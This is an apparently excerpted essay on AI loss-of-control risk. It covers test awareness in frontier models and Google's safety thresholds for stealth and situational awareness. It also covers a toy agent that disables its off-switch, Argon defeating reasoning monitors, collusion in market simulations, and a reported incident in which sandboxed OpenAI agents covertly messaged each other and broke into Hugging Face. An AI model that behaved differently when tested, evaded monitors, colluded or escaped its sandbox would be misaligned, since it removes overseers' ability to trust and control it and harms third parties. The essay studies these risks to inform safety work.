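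The results from 2026 are more worrying. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where researchers most need accurate results. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that test awareness is also much higher in that model, which Google released in autumn 2026, though how much this affects its results is unclear.

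The 29% figure doesn't show how well Mythos Preview can tell tests from real use. It is too low if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing this down. It also means little if the model suspects it is being tested in 29% of real conversations, because only a difference between the two rates weakens a test.

The switch example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a tenth of the agent's seven-step runs are tests, in which the operators shut it down as soon as it tampers, before it has earned anything. If the agent can't tell tests from real runs, disabling the switch is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units, less than the 4.70 from leaving it alone, so the agent never tampers. Now suppose 80% of tests contain a certain clue, such as an unusually tidy set of files, and only 5% of real runs do. When the agent sees the clue, it puts the probability of a test at 64% and leaves the switch alone.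 When it doesn't, the probability is only 2.3%, and it disables the switch. The agent therefore tampers in 20% of tests but 95% of real runs.

More realistic tests would help in two ways. If only half of the tests contained the clue, testers would see the agent tamper with the switch in the other half. If only 40% contained it, the agent would put the probability of a test at 6.6% even when it saw no clue. A 6.1% probability is enough to deter it, so it would leave the switch alone in real use too. An agent with a horizon of 20 steps would still disable the switch unless it put the probability of a test above 56%.

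Real models sometimes act more safely and sometimes less safely when they notice a test, according to a reader's comment summarising *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies*. A model may act less safely because it decides that the test measures its skill at deception and that it ought to pass. The comment adds that removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions reduced sabotage. Testers therefore can't assume that the true rate of bad behaviour is higher than the one they measured.

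### How instrumental reasoning became a threshold

Google has based one of its safety thresholds on situational awareness. Its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, mark the point where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) introduced two critical levels for instrumental reasoning. A model reaches Level 1 when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model reaches Level 2 when Google can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google placed both levels under "deceptive alignment", its name for the risk of AI systems deliberately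 undermining human control, and gave no opinion on how likely that was.

Google planned to respond to Level 1 with an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. In February 2025, it described this as an effective mitigation. By September, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described it as "one possible mitigation". Google now called the levels exploratory and illustrative, and set no criteria for judging whether a model's risk at those levels was acceptable. For Level 2, both versions proposed only further research.

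In April, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the two levels with one, called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Its definition uses almost the same words as the old Level 1, but it is a Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google updated in April 2026, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say the new levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

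The level became stricter in one way and looser in another. Once a model reaches it, Google now periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside the company, and adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. But Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, only at the critical levels, which in this area now concern how far models speed up or automate AI research. It also seems odd to put a model that might significantly undermine human control below the threshold for severe harm, since people need that control to deal with other problems.

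In Google's definition, instrumental reasoning makes situational awareness and stealth possible. In the switch example, situational awareness comes first, because the agent has to know about the switch before it can reason about disabling it. Real systems may do both, working out their situation and then reasoning from what they found. The definition also describes "enough" situational awareness and stealth only in terms of the harm that could result, so in practice test designers have to set the level.

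Flynn and colleagues describe the older levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively", which would be a propensity. But the definitions concern ability, so a model could reach Level 1 without ever deceiving anyone.

### The minimal set of capacities

Google sets its critical levels by working back from severe harms. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm, then looks for the minimal set of capacities the model must have to do so.

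For the older levels, Google relied on an analysis by Phuong and colleagues of three routes to severe harm, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. They argue that all three require basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, which they set at the 95th percentile. (Version 3.1 states the rule only for critical levels, but the new tracked level kept the same pair of capacities.)

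A minimal set may omit things that the harm also requires. This pair, for instance, omits planning, though an agent with a six-step planning horizon leaves its switch alone however stealthy it is. Such an omission is fairly safe, because a model then reaches the threshold too early. Including a capacity that the harm doesn't need is more dangerous, because a model could then cause the harm while still below the threshold.

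The rule can go wrong in this way if Google overlooks a route. Suppose one route requires situational awareness and stealth, and another requires stealth and skill at persuasion. A model that lacks situational awareness can't take the first route but might still take the second, because stealth is the only capacity that both require.

### What Google's assessments conclude

In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. It concluded that the model had reached neither of the two instrumental reasoning levels. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on these challenges, with lower scores on several, though it did better on some machine learning research tasks.

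Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's experts agreed that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness.

By October 2026, Google was less confident. In its summary for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by thezvi, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the Stealth and Situational Awareness level. Less than a year earlier, it had judged that Gemini 3 Pro lacked the skills that an almost identical definition requires. The newer statement doesn't mean that Argon has reached the level, or even that Google thinks it is close.

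Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses the model's alignment and the overall risk of losing control of it. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI now does some parts of the work.

Two weeks after making Argon widely available, Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Google says that Carbon uses the same layers of safeguards as Argon and has worked for days at a time on difficult engineering problems. Carbon may not share Argon's limits even if it shares its safeguards, so the conclusion about Argon may not apply to Carbon.

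### The inability argument

Google's reply to the outside testers was an inability argument, which holds that a system can't cause a given harm because it lacks a capacity the harm requires. For stealth and situational awareness, the argument has four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires both abilities, each at a stated level.
2. A model with both abilities would do well on the tests for both.
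3. This model does badly on at least one set of tests.
4. The model won't gain the missing ability between the tests and its use.

If all four premises are true, the model can't cause the harm. The argument is attractive because nobody has to find out what the model would do if it could cause the harm. The testers' evidence that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes deceives people doesn't contradict any of the premises.

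The first premise holds only if there is no other route to the harm, and it is weaker for situational awareness than for stealth. Situational awareness consists partly of information, which people can supply. *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* gave some models instructions that encouraged situational awareness. Stealth is more of a skill, so it is harder to teach in a paragraph. The argument also sets the threshold for situational awareness at a basic level and the threshold for stealth at the level of the best humans. Models will probably reach the lower threshold first, and the argument will then depend on stealth alone.

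The fourth premise is a claim about the future, and it may stop being true if developers add tools or a memory after testing, as in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. Developers can check whether it still holds by testing again after each substantial change, but only if they notice that the change is substantial.

Phuong and colleagues give two versions of their conclusion about scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's. In the summary on DeepMind's website, they say that a model that fails their tests very likely isn't capable of successful scheming. In the version the AAAI published, they say that such a model is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. The second claim is stated more confidently but covers less, since a scheme could succeed without doing severe harm. Confidence in either version should depend largely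 on the second premise, that the tests would detect the abilities.

### Requiring two positive results

Because Google's level combines two abilities, a developer might act only when the tests for both are positive. Suppose each test detects its ability in 90% of the models that have it, and the errors are independent. Both tests would then be positive for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of models with both abilities, and the developer would miss the other 19%.

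The developer could act on a single positive result instead. If each test also wrongly reports an absent ability 10% of the time, this is how often the developer would flag a model under each rule:

| The model really has | Two positive results needed | One positive result enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | 81% | 99% |
| One of them | 9% | 91% |
| Neither | 1% | 19% |

The looser rule misses very few dangerous models, but it also flags nearly every model that understands its situation and is poor at stealth. These false alarms may be worth accepting if the response is inexpensive monitoring, but may not be if it is delaying a release.

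Under the stricter rule, the developer misses 10% of models with both abilities if the two tests always fail on the same models, and 20% if they never fail on the same ones. Independent errors fall between these best and worst cases.

A negative result also becomes less reassuring as models improve. Suppose 5% of new models have both abilities, and models without both never get two positive results. A model that the stricter rule doesn't flag then has about a 1% chance of having both abilities. If half of new models have them, the chance is 16%. "Almost certainly incapable" might therefore be fair for a model that failed the tests in 2025 but too strong for a later model with the same scores.

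Google allows a safety margin for uncertainty. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it adds safeguards as though the model had. This should reduce the number of dangerous models it misses, but it is hard to say by how much, because researchers can measure how often a test detects an ability only if they have models they already know have it.

### When tests fail to bring out an ability

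Testers may also miss an ability because they didn't give the model a proper chance to show it, which researchers call under-elicitation. Unclear instructions, missing tools and too few attempts can all cause it. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at the challenges, along with software that led it to reason and reflect before acting. Google also checked samples of the transcripts for failures caused by faults in the test environment.

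Fifty attempts may not reveal a rare success, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of failing them all. For some harms this would be a serious gap, because a criminal who asks a model to break into a computer may need it to succeed only once. Stealth is different, because overseers can respond to a failed attempt. In the version of the switch example where operators immediately shut down an agent that tries and fails, the agent needs about a 94% chance of success before trying is worthwhile. A very low success rate at stealth is therefore reassuring, as long as people notice the failures.

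Poor elicitation also makes independent errors less likely, because a bad set-up can spoil both tests at once. If testers get nothing useful out of the model a fifth of the time, and otherwise detect each ability 90% of the time, they will get two positive results for only about 65% of models with both abilities (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9) and miss the other 35%.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report claims that its models' deception abilities on complex tasks are weak, but acknowledges that the company lacks high confidence in its elicitation of those abilities. The report also claims that the models lack consistent dangerous goals, so the case for safety doesn't rest on inability alone.

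### From ability to propensity

Once a model has both abilities, the developer can no longer rely on the inability argument and has to show that the model is unlikely to use them in harmful ways, or that safeguards would stop it. At its tracked level, Google can approve a model if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, or if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that significant harm would require. An agent with a large enough penalty for defying its operators would meet the second condition.

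Developers have begun to collect such evidence. In a 2026 post, Anthropic describes simulations with at least fourteen models from six developers. It separates harmful compliance, where a model carries out a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where it acts on a motive of its own against the user's instructions. The distinction is useful because a model that obeys every harmful request may need better safeguards against misuse, but its obedience isn't evidence that it would resist shutdown.

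Test awareness is likely to distort tests of propensity more than tests of ability. It spoils a test of ability only if it makes the model do worse than it could, either on purpose or by accident, as may have happened with the faulty calculator. A test of propensity is spoiled if the model simply behaves well when it thinks someone is watching, which it might do out of a habit from training, without any hidden plan. A model reaches Google's tracked level partly by being good at working out its circumstances, so developers come to depend on evidence about propensity at about the time when that evidence becomes hardest to trust.

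Evidence from real use avoids part of this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release can no longer be the main basis for control, and recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. But monitoring can still miss rare incidents. If reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen runs and find no incidents, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%, which would still allow nearly 1,000 incidents in a million runs. If the reviewers would notice only half of all incidents, the upper limit doubles.

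How many incidents people notice depends on how well the model hides them. thezvi reports that people can normally read Argon's written reasoning, but that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive. Doing so makes Argon perform worse on hard tasks, presumably because it needs to write out its reasoning to solve them. If so, monitors that read this reasoning should be more reliable on hard tasks than on easy ones. But easy tasks, such as deleting a log or changing a setting, can still do a lot of damage.

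## Whether the capacities improve together

The agent in the switch example needs to forecast the danger, plan at least seven steps ahead and know that it has a switch. Suppose a new AI system has a 10% chance of being above the dangerous level for each of these capacities. If the capacities are independent, the chance that it is above all three levels is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they always rise and fall together, a system above one level is above all three, so the chance is 10%.

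Real abilities probably fall somewhere in between. The table below assumes that scores on each capacity follow a normal distribution and that every pair of capacities has the same correlation, which is 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for scores that always rise and fall together.

| Correlation | Chance that all three are above the dangerous level | Chance that the other two are, if one is |
|---|---|---|
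| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 16% |
| 0.73 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 56% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Suppose testers find that a model plans dangerously well. If the correlation between capacities is 1, they can infer its forecasting and self-knowledge from that result, and one overall score would have been just as informative. They can infer nothing about the other two if the correlation is 0. Much of the dispute about decomposition therefore depends on the actual correlation, as does Chalmers's premise that other capacities improve along with a self-amplifying one.

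Other parts of the risk may rise with ability too. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect this. More capable systems are more likely to work against their developers without anyone noticing, people will use them more and give them more access, and they will be better at gaining power or causing harm. If each factor tripled, their product would rise 27-fold. The post's guess is that, without special precautions, systems that make AI research three times as fast would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover, rising to 5% for systems that make it ten times as fast and 25% for systems that fully automate it. These are only guesses, but they show why someone might prefer to track a single measure of overall ability.

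### What a common factor is

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explains this. Researchers now apply factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, to AI systems. Here are some invented scores for six models, in order of release.

| Model | Forecasting | Planning | Coding |
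|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| F | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The three tests rank the models in nearly the same order, and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.886. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying scores, called factors, that could produce such a pattern. In this case one is nearly enough. If we give each model a single score, which here is just its average, that score explains 92% of the variance, meaning the differences between the models across all three tests. For K tests that all have the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K, or (1 + 2 × 0.886)/3 here. If the tests were unrelated, it would be only a third. (This calculation uses principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that some of the studies below also use.)

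A common factor need not be a cause. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words won't make their feet grow. Release date could play the same role in the table as age does in this example. Developers may have collected more forecasting data, planning problems and code every year in three separate efforts.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes "psychometric g", a pattern in test scores, from "psychological g", a single capacity that produces the pattern. Finding the pattern doesn't establish that the capacity exists. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a common factor will also appear if each test draws on its own selection of many small skills, because the selections overlap.

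### One factor or several

Early studies of language models disagreed about how many factors there are. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. The factors were related but far from identical. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning.

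Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor and a smaller one for specialised knowledge, reading and writing. They started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed the many near-copies. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% typical in people. They left open whether this factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have learned.

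More recent studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor fits ten widely used tests, but attributes this partly to a flaw in the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in its data, though up to three factors are larger than chance would produce. These results are compatible because a large common factor can exist alongside smaller ones.

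| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from one collection, HELM | Three factors, the largest with 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66%, plus a smaller one |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor with 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |

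The last row shows that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of Krakauer's tests, with newer models doing better. He therefore compared each model's score with the score expected for its release date. Models that beat the expected score on one test still tended to beat it on the others, so release date doesn't fully explain the common factor.

Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the later group has only four models, and even unrelated scores from four models on four tests would typically produce a first factor of about that size. He acknowledges that he has too little data to confirm the change.

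His other evidence is that most of the correlations between tests become negative once he subtracts the common factor, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. The average isn't informative, though, because subtracting a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces it to about −0.25, whatever the models are like. It is more interesting that two pairs of tests still go together, competition mathematics with advanced science and school arithmetic with writing code. But the first pair's correlation was 0.92 in the earlier period and only 0.13 in the next, so I wouldn't rely much on that pair either.

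### Epoch's index

The best-known single score for AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind it, which places each AI system's "capability" and each test's difficulty on the same scale. A system's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. This lets researchers compare old and new systems even if they were never given the same test.

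The evidence for a single scale is that it fits the scores well. The index itself is not evidence, because it assumes such a scale. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, which means that the tests tend to rank models in a similar order. The median is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. If the capacities in the opening example were as closely related as these tests, the chance that all three were above the dangerous level would be about 3%. This is over thirty times the chance if the capacities were independent, but only a third of the chance if they always moved together.

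Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the data behind the index, which combines 39 tests, for patterns other than general capability. The first component explains about half of the variance, and the second is only borderline significant. Models score highly on the second component if they are good at tasks that involve acting on a computer but relatively poor at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

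The post describes two possible explanations for the first component, which would produce much the same test scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can't improve the model at one task without improving it at the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one.

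The post counts "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task by itself, without making its models exceptional at mathematics. If that is right, skill at acting on a computer can improve partly on its own. This skill is closer to planning than answering exam questions is. However, the models with the highest and lowest Claudiness date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may differ less.

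Hutter's worry about scales also applies to the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. So equal gains on the index may not be equal gains in planning.

### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the tasks instead. They define 18 scales in advance, covering abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five areas of knowledge, and two features that make questions harder in other ways, such as length. To build a profile of a model, they do the following:

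1. GPT-4o uses written guidelines to rate how much each question demands on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about what someone falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers.
2. The model answers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. For each scale, the researchers select questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot the model's success rate against the level of demand.
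4. The model's ability on the scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

On natural science, this gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an ability of 4.3. Adding thousands of very hard questions to the collection would lower the model's average score but leave the 4.3 roughly unchanged. Unlike a factor score, the 4.3 also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

A model's ability profile can explain why it fails a task. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale, and its strength on the third won't help. The inability argument applies the same reasoning to a harmful task.

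To predict success on individual questions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each of 15 models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the question is to guess. They judged the predictions by how often a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would achieve 50%. The programs averaged 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new collections of tests. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions also reached 84% on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones. (Microsoft's *ADeLe* advertises about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This looks like the score for those models on familiar tasks, and it isn't the percentage of predictions that were correct.)

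These results are good evidence that the scales capture something real, but weaker evidence that we need all 18, since six did about as well. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's average score can't distinguish one question from another. That makes it an easy baseline to beat. A fairer baseline would combine one overall ability score per model with one difficulty rating per question.

The profiles also show abilities improving separately. Larger models did better mainly on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason step by step before answering improved most on logic, numbers, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, even when they were quite small. Two developers could therefore raise their models' average scores by the same amount and end up with different profiles. The 18 scales were mostly weakly or moderately correlated, but these correlations describe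 which demands occur together in questions, not whether a model that is strong on one scale tends to be strong on another.

### Definitions of AGI that count abilities

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also start from a list of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence that puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow skills at the bottom. A system can score up to 10% in each of ten areas, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

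GPT-5 scored full marks in two areas and zero in another. A system that scored 5.7 in every area would have the same total despite having very different abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares averages that penalise weak areas to different degrees. With a geometric mean, for instance, GPT-5's one zero would reduce its total to zero.

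To assess a particular danger, it would be better to check only the capacities the harm requires, each against its own dangerous level, than to combine all the scores into one. An ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for the lack of a required capacity. A geometric mean avoids this, but a single zero can make a system look harmless even if the harm doesn't require that capacity.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ability-based definition excludes autonomous agency, so a system could in principle score 100% without acting towards goals of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the ten areas equally, since the underlying theory doesn't settle how to weight them. The profile is still useful because it shows gaps, including the serious weakness in storing long-term memories that such tests have found.

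Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, distinguish how much a system can do from how evenly it does it. They plot the system's success rate against task difficulty. They call the area under the curve the system's "capability" and measure its "generality" by how steeply the curve falls.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent succeeds at every task up to difficulty 5 and fails at every harder one, while the other's success rate falls steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10. If we plot success rate against difficulty, the area under both curves is 5, but the first curve falls more steeply, so the first agent is more general in this sense.

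Which agent is more dangerous depends on the harm. If the harm requires a single task of difficulty 7, the first agent can't do it and the second succeeds 30% of the time. If it requires five separate tasks of difficulty 3, the first agent always succeeds, while the second manages all five only 17% of the time (0.7^5). A system's generality therefore has no fixed relation to its risk, even when we know how much it can do overall. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture whether an agent can work in very different fields, which is what most people mean by generality.

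They add a third factor, "control", which is high when an agent's behaviour varies little. They argue that more control makes an agent safer, as long as its goals are safe. The agent in the switch example behaves exactly the same way every time, but it still disables its switch.

### What the correlations leave out

Correlations depend heavily on which models researchers include. If we drop the two oldest models from the invented table, the common factor's share falls from 92% to 82%. If we instead keep all six and add a Go program that scores 70 for planning and 0 for everything else, the correlation between planning and forecasting falls from 0.89 to 0.18. The studies above cover language models, almost all built for many uses, so they can't show that planning and forecasting go together in specialised systems.

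Factor analysis can also miss an ability entirely. The ADeLe Team, which developed the 18 scales, points out that an ability shared by nearly every model, or lacking in nearly every model, explains no differences between them and so doesn't appear as a factor. If no current model could usefully rewrite its own code, for example, self-modification wouldn't appear as a factor until some models learned to do it. The team thinks this, along with the narrow range of tests used, helps explain why different studies have found one, two or three factors.

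The range of abilities tested is the main problem for applying these findings to instrumental reasoning. None of the 18 scales measures planning ahead, self-modification or situational awareness, and the usual tests of mathematics, science and coding measure them indirectly at best. The correlation of 0.73 between ordinary tests may therefore not hold for the capacities that matter most here.

There is little direct evidence, but the tests of situational awareness described earlier suggest a looser connection. Models' general knowledge only partly predicted their scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, and Gemini 3 Pro improved on some research tasks but not on Google's eleven situational awareness challenges.

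Correlations also can't show what would happen if a developer trained a model for one ability alone. If the link between the capacities is contingent, a developer could improve planning without improving situational awareness, or decline to train models to modify themselves. The capacities would still improve together as long as customers wanted all of them, and forecasting and long-range planning are both commercially valuable. If the link is deep, holding one capacity back would be much harder, because training for anything useful would also improve the rest.

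Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained for, to see whether models with more general ability do better, but admits that it's hard to know what a model has seen in training. A more direct experiment would be to train copies of a model only on long planning problems, and measure their forecasting and situational awareness before and after. A second group of copies would need the same amount of unrelated training, since any extra training might improve all three capacities. If only planning improved, testers could infer little about the other two capacities from a high planning score in models trained this way, and would have to measure each one.

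## Risks that separate study of capacities can miss

Correlations between capacities describe what a single model can do. Developers also connect models to each other and to ordinary programs, and the combined system may have a capacity that none of its parts has. Testing each part separately would then miss that capacity, however accurate the tests were.

### Drexler's services model

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to be a collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating text or designing machinery. If one of the services were developing new services, the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted, even if no single system in it could.

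Drexler also argues that rapid improvement doesn't need an agent that modifies itself. If AI keeps advancing, it will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The research process as a whole then improves, while each system in it stays stable and helps build other stable systems. Drexler thinks a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than these systems and would offer little that they didn't. So an intelligence explosion could happen without such an agent, though Thorstad's bottlenecks could still slow it down.

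Translation is Drexler's example of a safe service. A translator could have superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but each job ends when the text is finished. If developers optimised it for efficiency as well as quality, it would spend its computation only on translating. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to limit Bostrom's convergence thesis, since even a very intelligent system can have a goal that it completes in a minute, and such a short goal gives it little reason to gather resources or protect itself. Similarly, the agent in the switch example leaves the switch alone if its work lasts six steps or fewer.

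In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with Drexler that AI services will exceed human ability in many ways before any single system does. But he thinks Drexler probably underestimates how much the services will come to resemble a single agent with goals. He also thinks the model may fit the early years of AI better than the period when AI becomes truly dangerous.

Since 2019, companies have mostly trained broad models and adapted them to many tasks, instead of training a separate system for each one. Drexler's framework allows for this, since a service can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. But if many services use the same model, they may share its faults.

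Drexler accepts that organisations and some advanced agents may tend towards convergent goals. He also accepts that researchers need to learn more about how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services.

### A loop that plans

Suppose someone builds a system for the switch example from three limited parts:

- A *forecaster* estimates the chance that the operators will switch the system off in the next step, with and without the switch disabled.
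- A *comparator* looks one step ahead. For each plan, it takes the value of the steps it has already counted, adds one unit for another step, and multiplies the result by the chance of surviving that step. It also subtracts the two units that disabling the switch costs.
- A *controller* passes the forecasts to the comparator, saves the results, and repeats this a set number of times. It then carries out the plan with the higher value.

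The forecaster doesn't choose anything, the comparator never looks beyond one step, and the controller only follows a fixed routine. Testers who examined each part separately would find none that could plan seven steps ahead. But the saved values equal the totals the original agent calculated, so the controller leaves the switch alone after six passes and disables it after seven. The loop as a whole is reasoning instrumentally, with a planning horizon equal to the number of passes.

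This supports both Ngo's worry that limited services can together form an agent and Drexler's claim that a system built from services is easier to inspect and restrict. Anyone who reads the controller's code can see how many passes it makes and that it has permission to disable the switch. They could limit it to six passes, remove the permission or require a person to approve each plan.

These safeguards take little effort to add, but someone has to study the whole loop to see that it needs them. The operators may also want more passes, because looking further ahead improves ordinary plans too. If they raise the limit from six to seven to get better schedules, the system will also disable its switch, even though none of its parts has changed.

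### Abilities that belong to a group

A large group of agents may have no controller to inspect. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence could first appear in such a group, with each agent contributing skills that others lack, and calls this "patchwork AGI". In the paper's example, four agents can produce a financial report together even if none of them could do so alone. One agent coordinates the work and writes the summary, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends.

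Suppose each agent succeeds at its own part 90% of the time and at each of the other three parts 20% of the time. Working alone, an agent would complete the whole report less than 1% of the time (0.9 × 0.2³). If each agent did only its own part, the group would succeed about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

That calculation assumes the agents lose nothing when they pass work to each other. If each of three handovers works half the time, the group's success rate falls to 8%. Raising the reliability of handovers to 95% raises the success rate to 56%, without making any agent better at its job. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of agents that take on different roles. Better routing or less noisy communication can push a group into coordinated work, and tests of individual agents would not detect the change. The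 model is simplified, but the same thing could plausibly happen when a company upgrades the software that connects its agents.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that a group routinely completes but no member can do alone. They also suggest tracking how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form lasting, closely connected clusters. The group might also include people, for instance if agents set the objectives and hired people to do physical work.

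Groups can also develop propensities that their members don't show alone. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) describes market simulations in which language models divided up products or competed less without being told to collude. Each agent was doing well at its assigned goal, so auditing the agents one at a time could have found nothing wrong.

Drexler thinks collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, at least when the systems only answer questions. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI showed how far collusion could go among systems that could also take actions.

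### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI systems exploit software weaknesses. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, in separate environments that were supposed to block contact with other agents and the internet. Some agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service. They later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

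Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

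The agents divided up the work. One agent, which had the same task as another but a larger budget, took over that agent's research and then assigned hundreds of jobs to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the rest useful information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time. The agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests and made confident predictions that were wrong.

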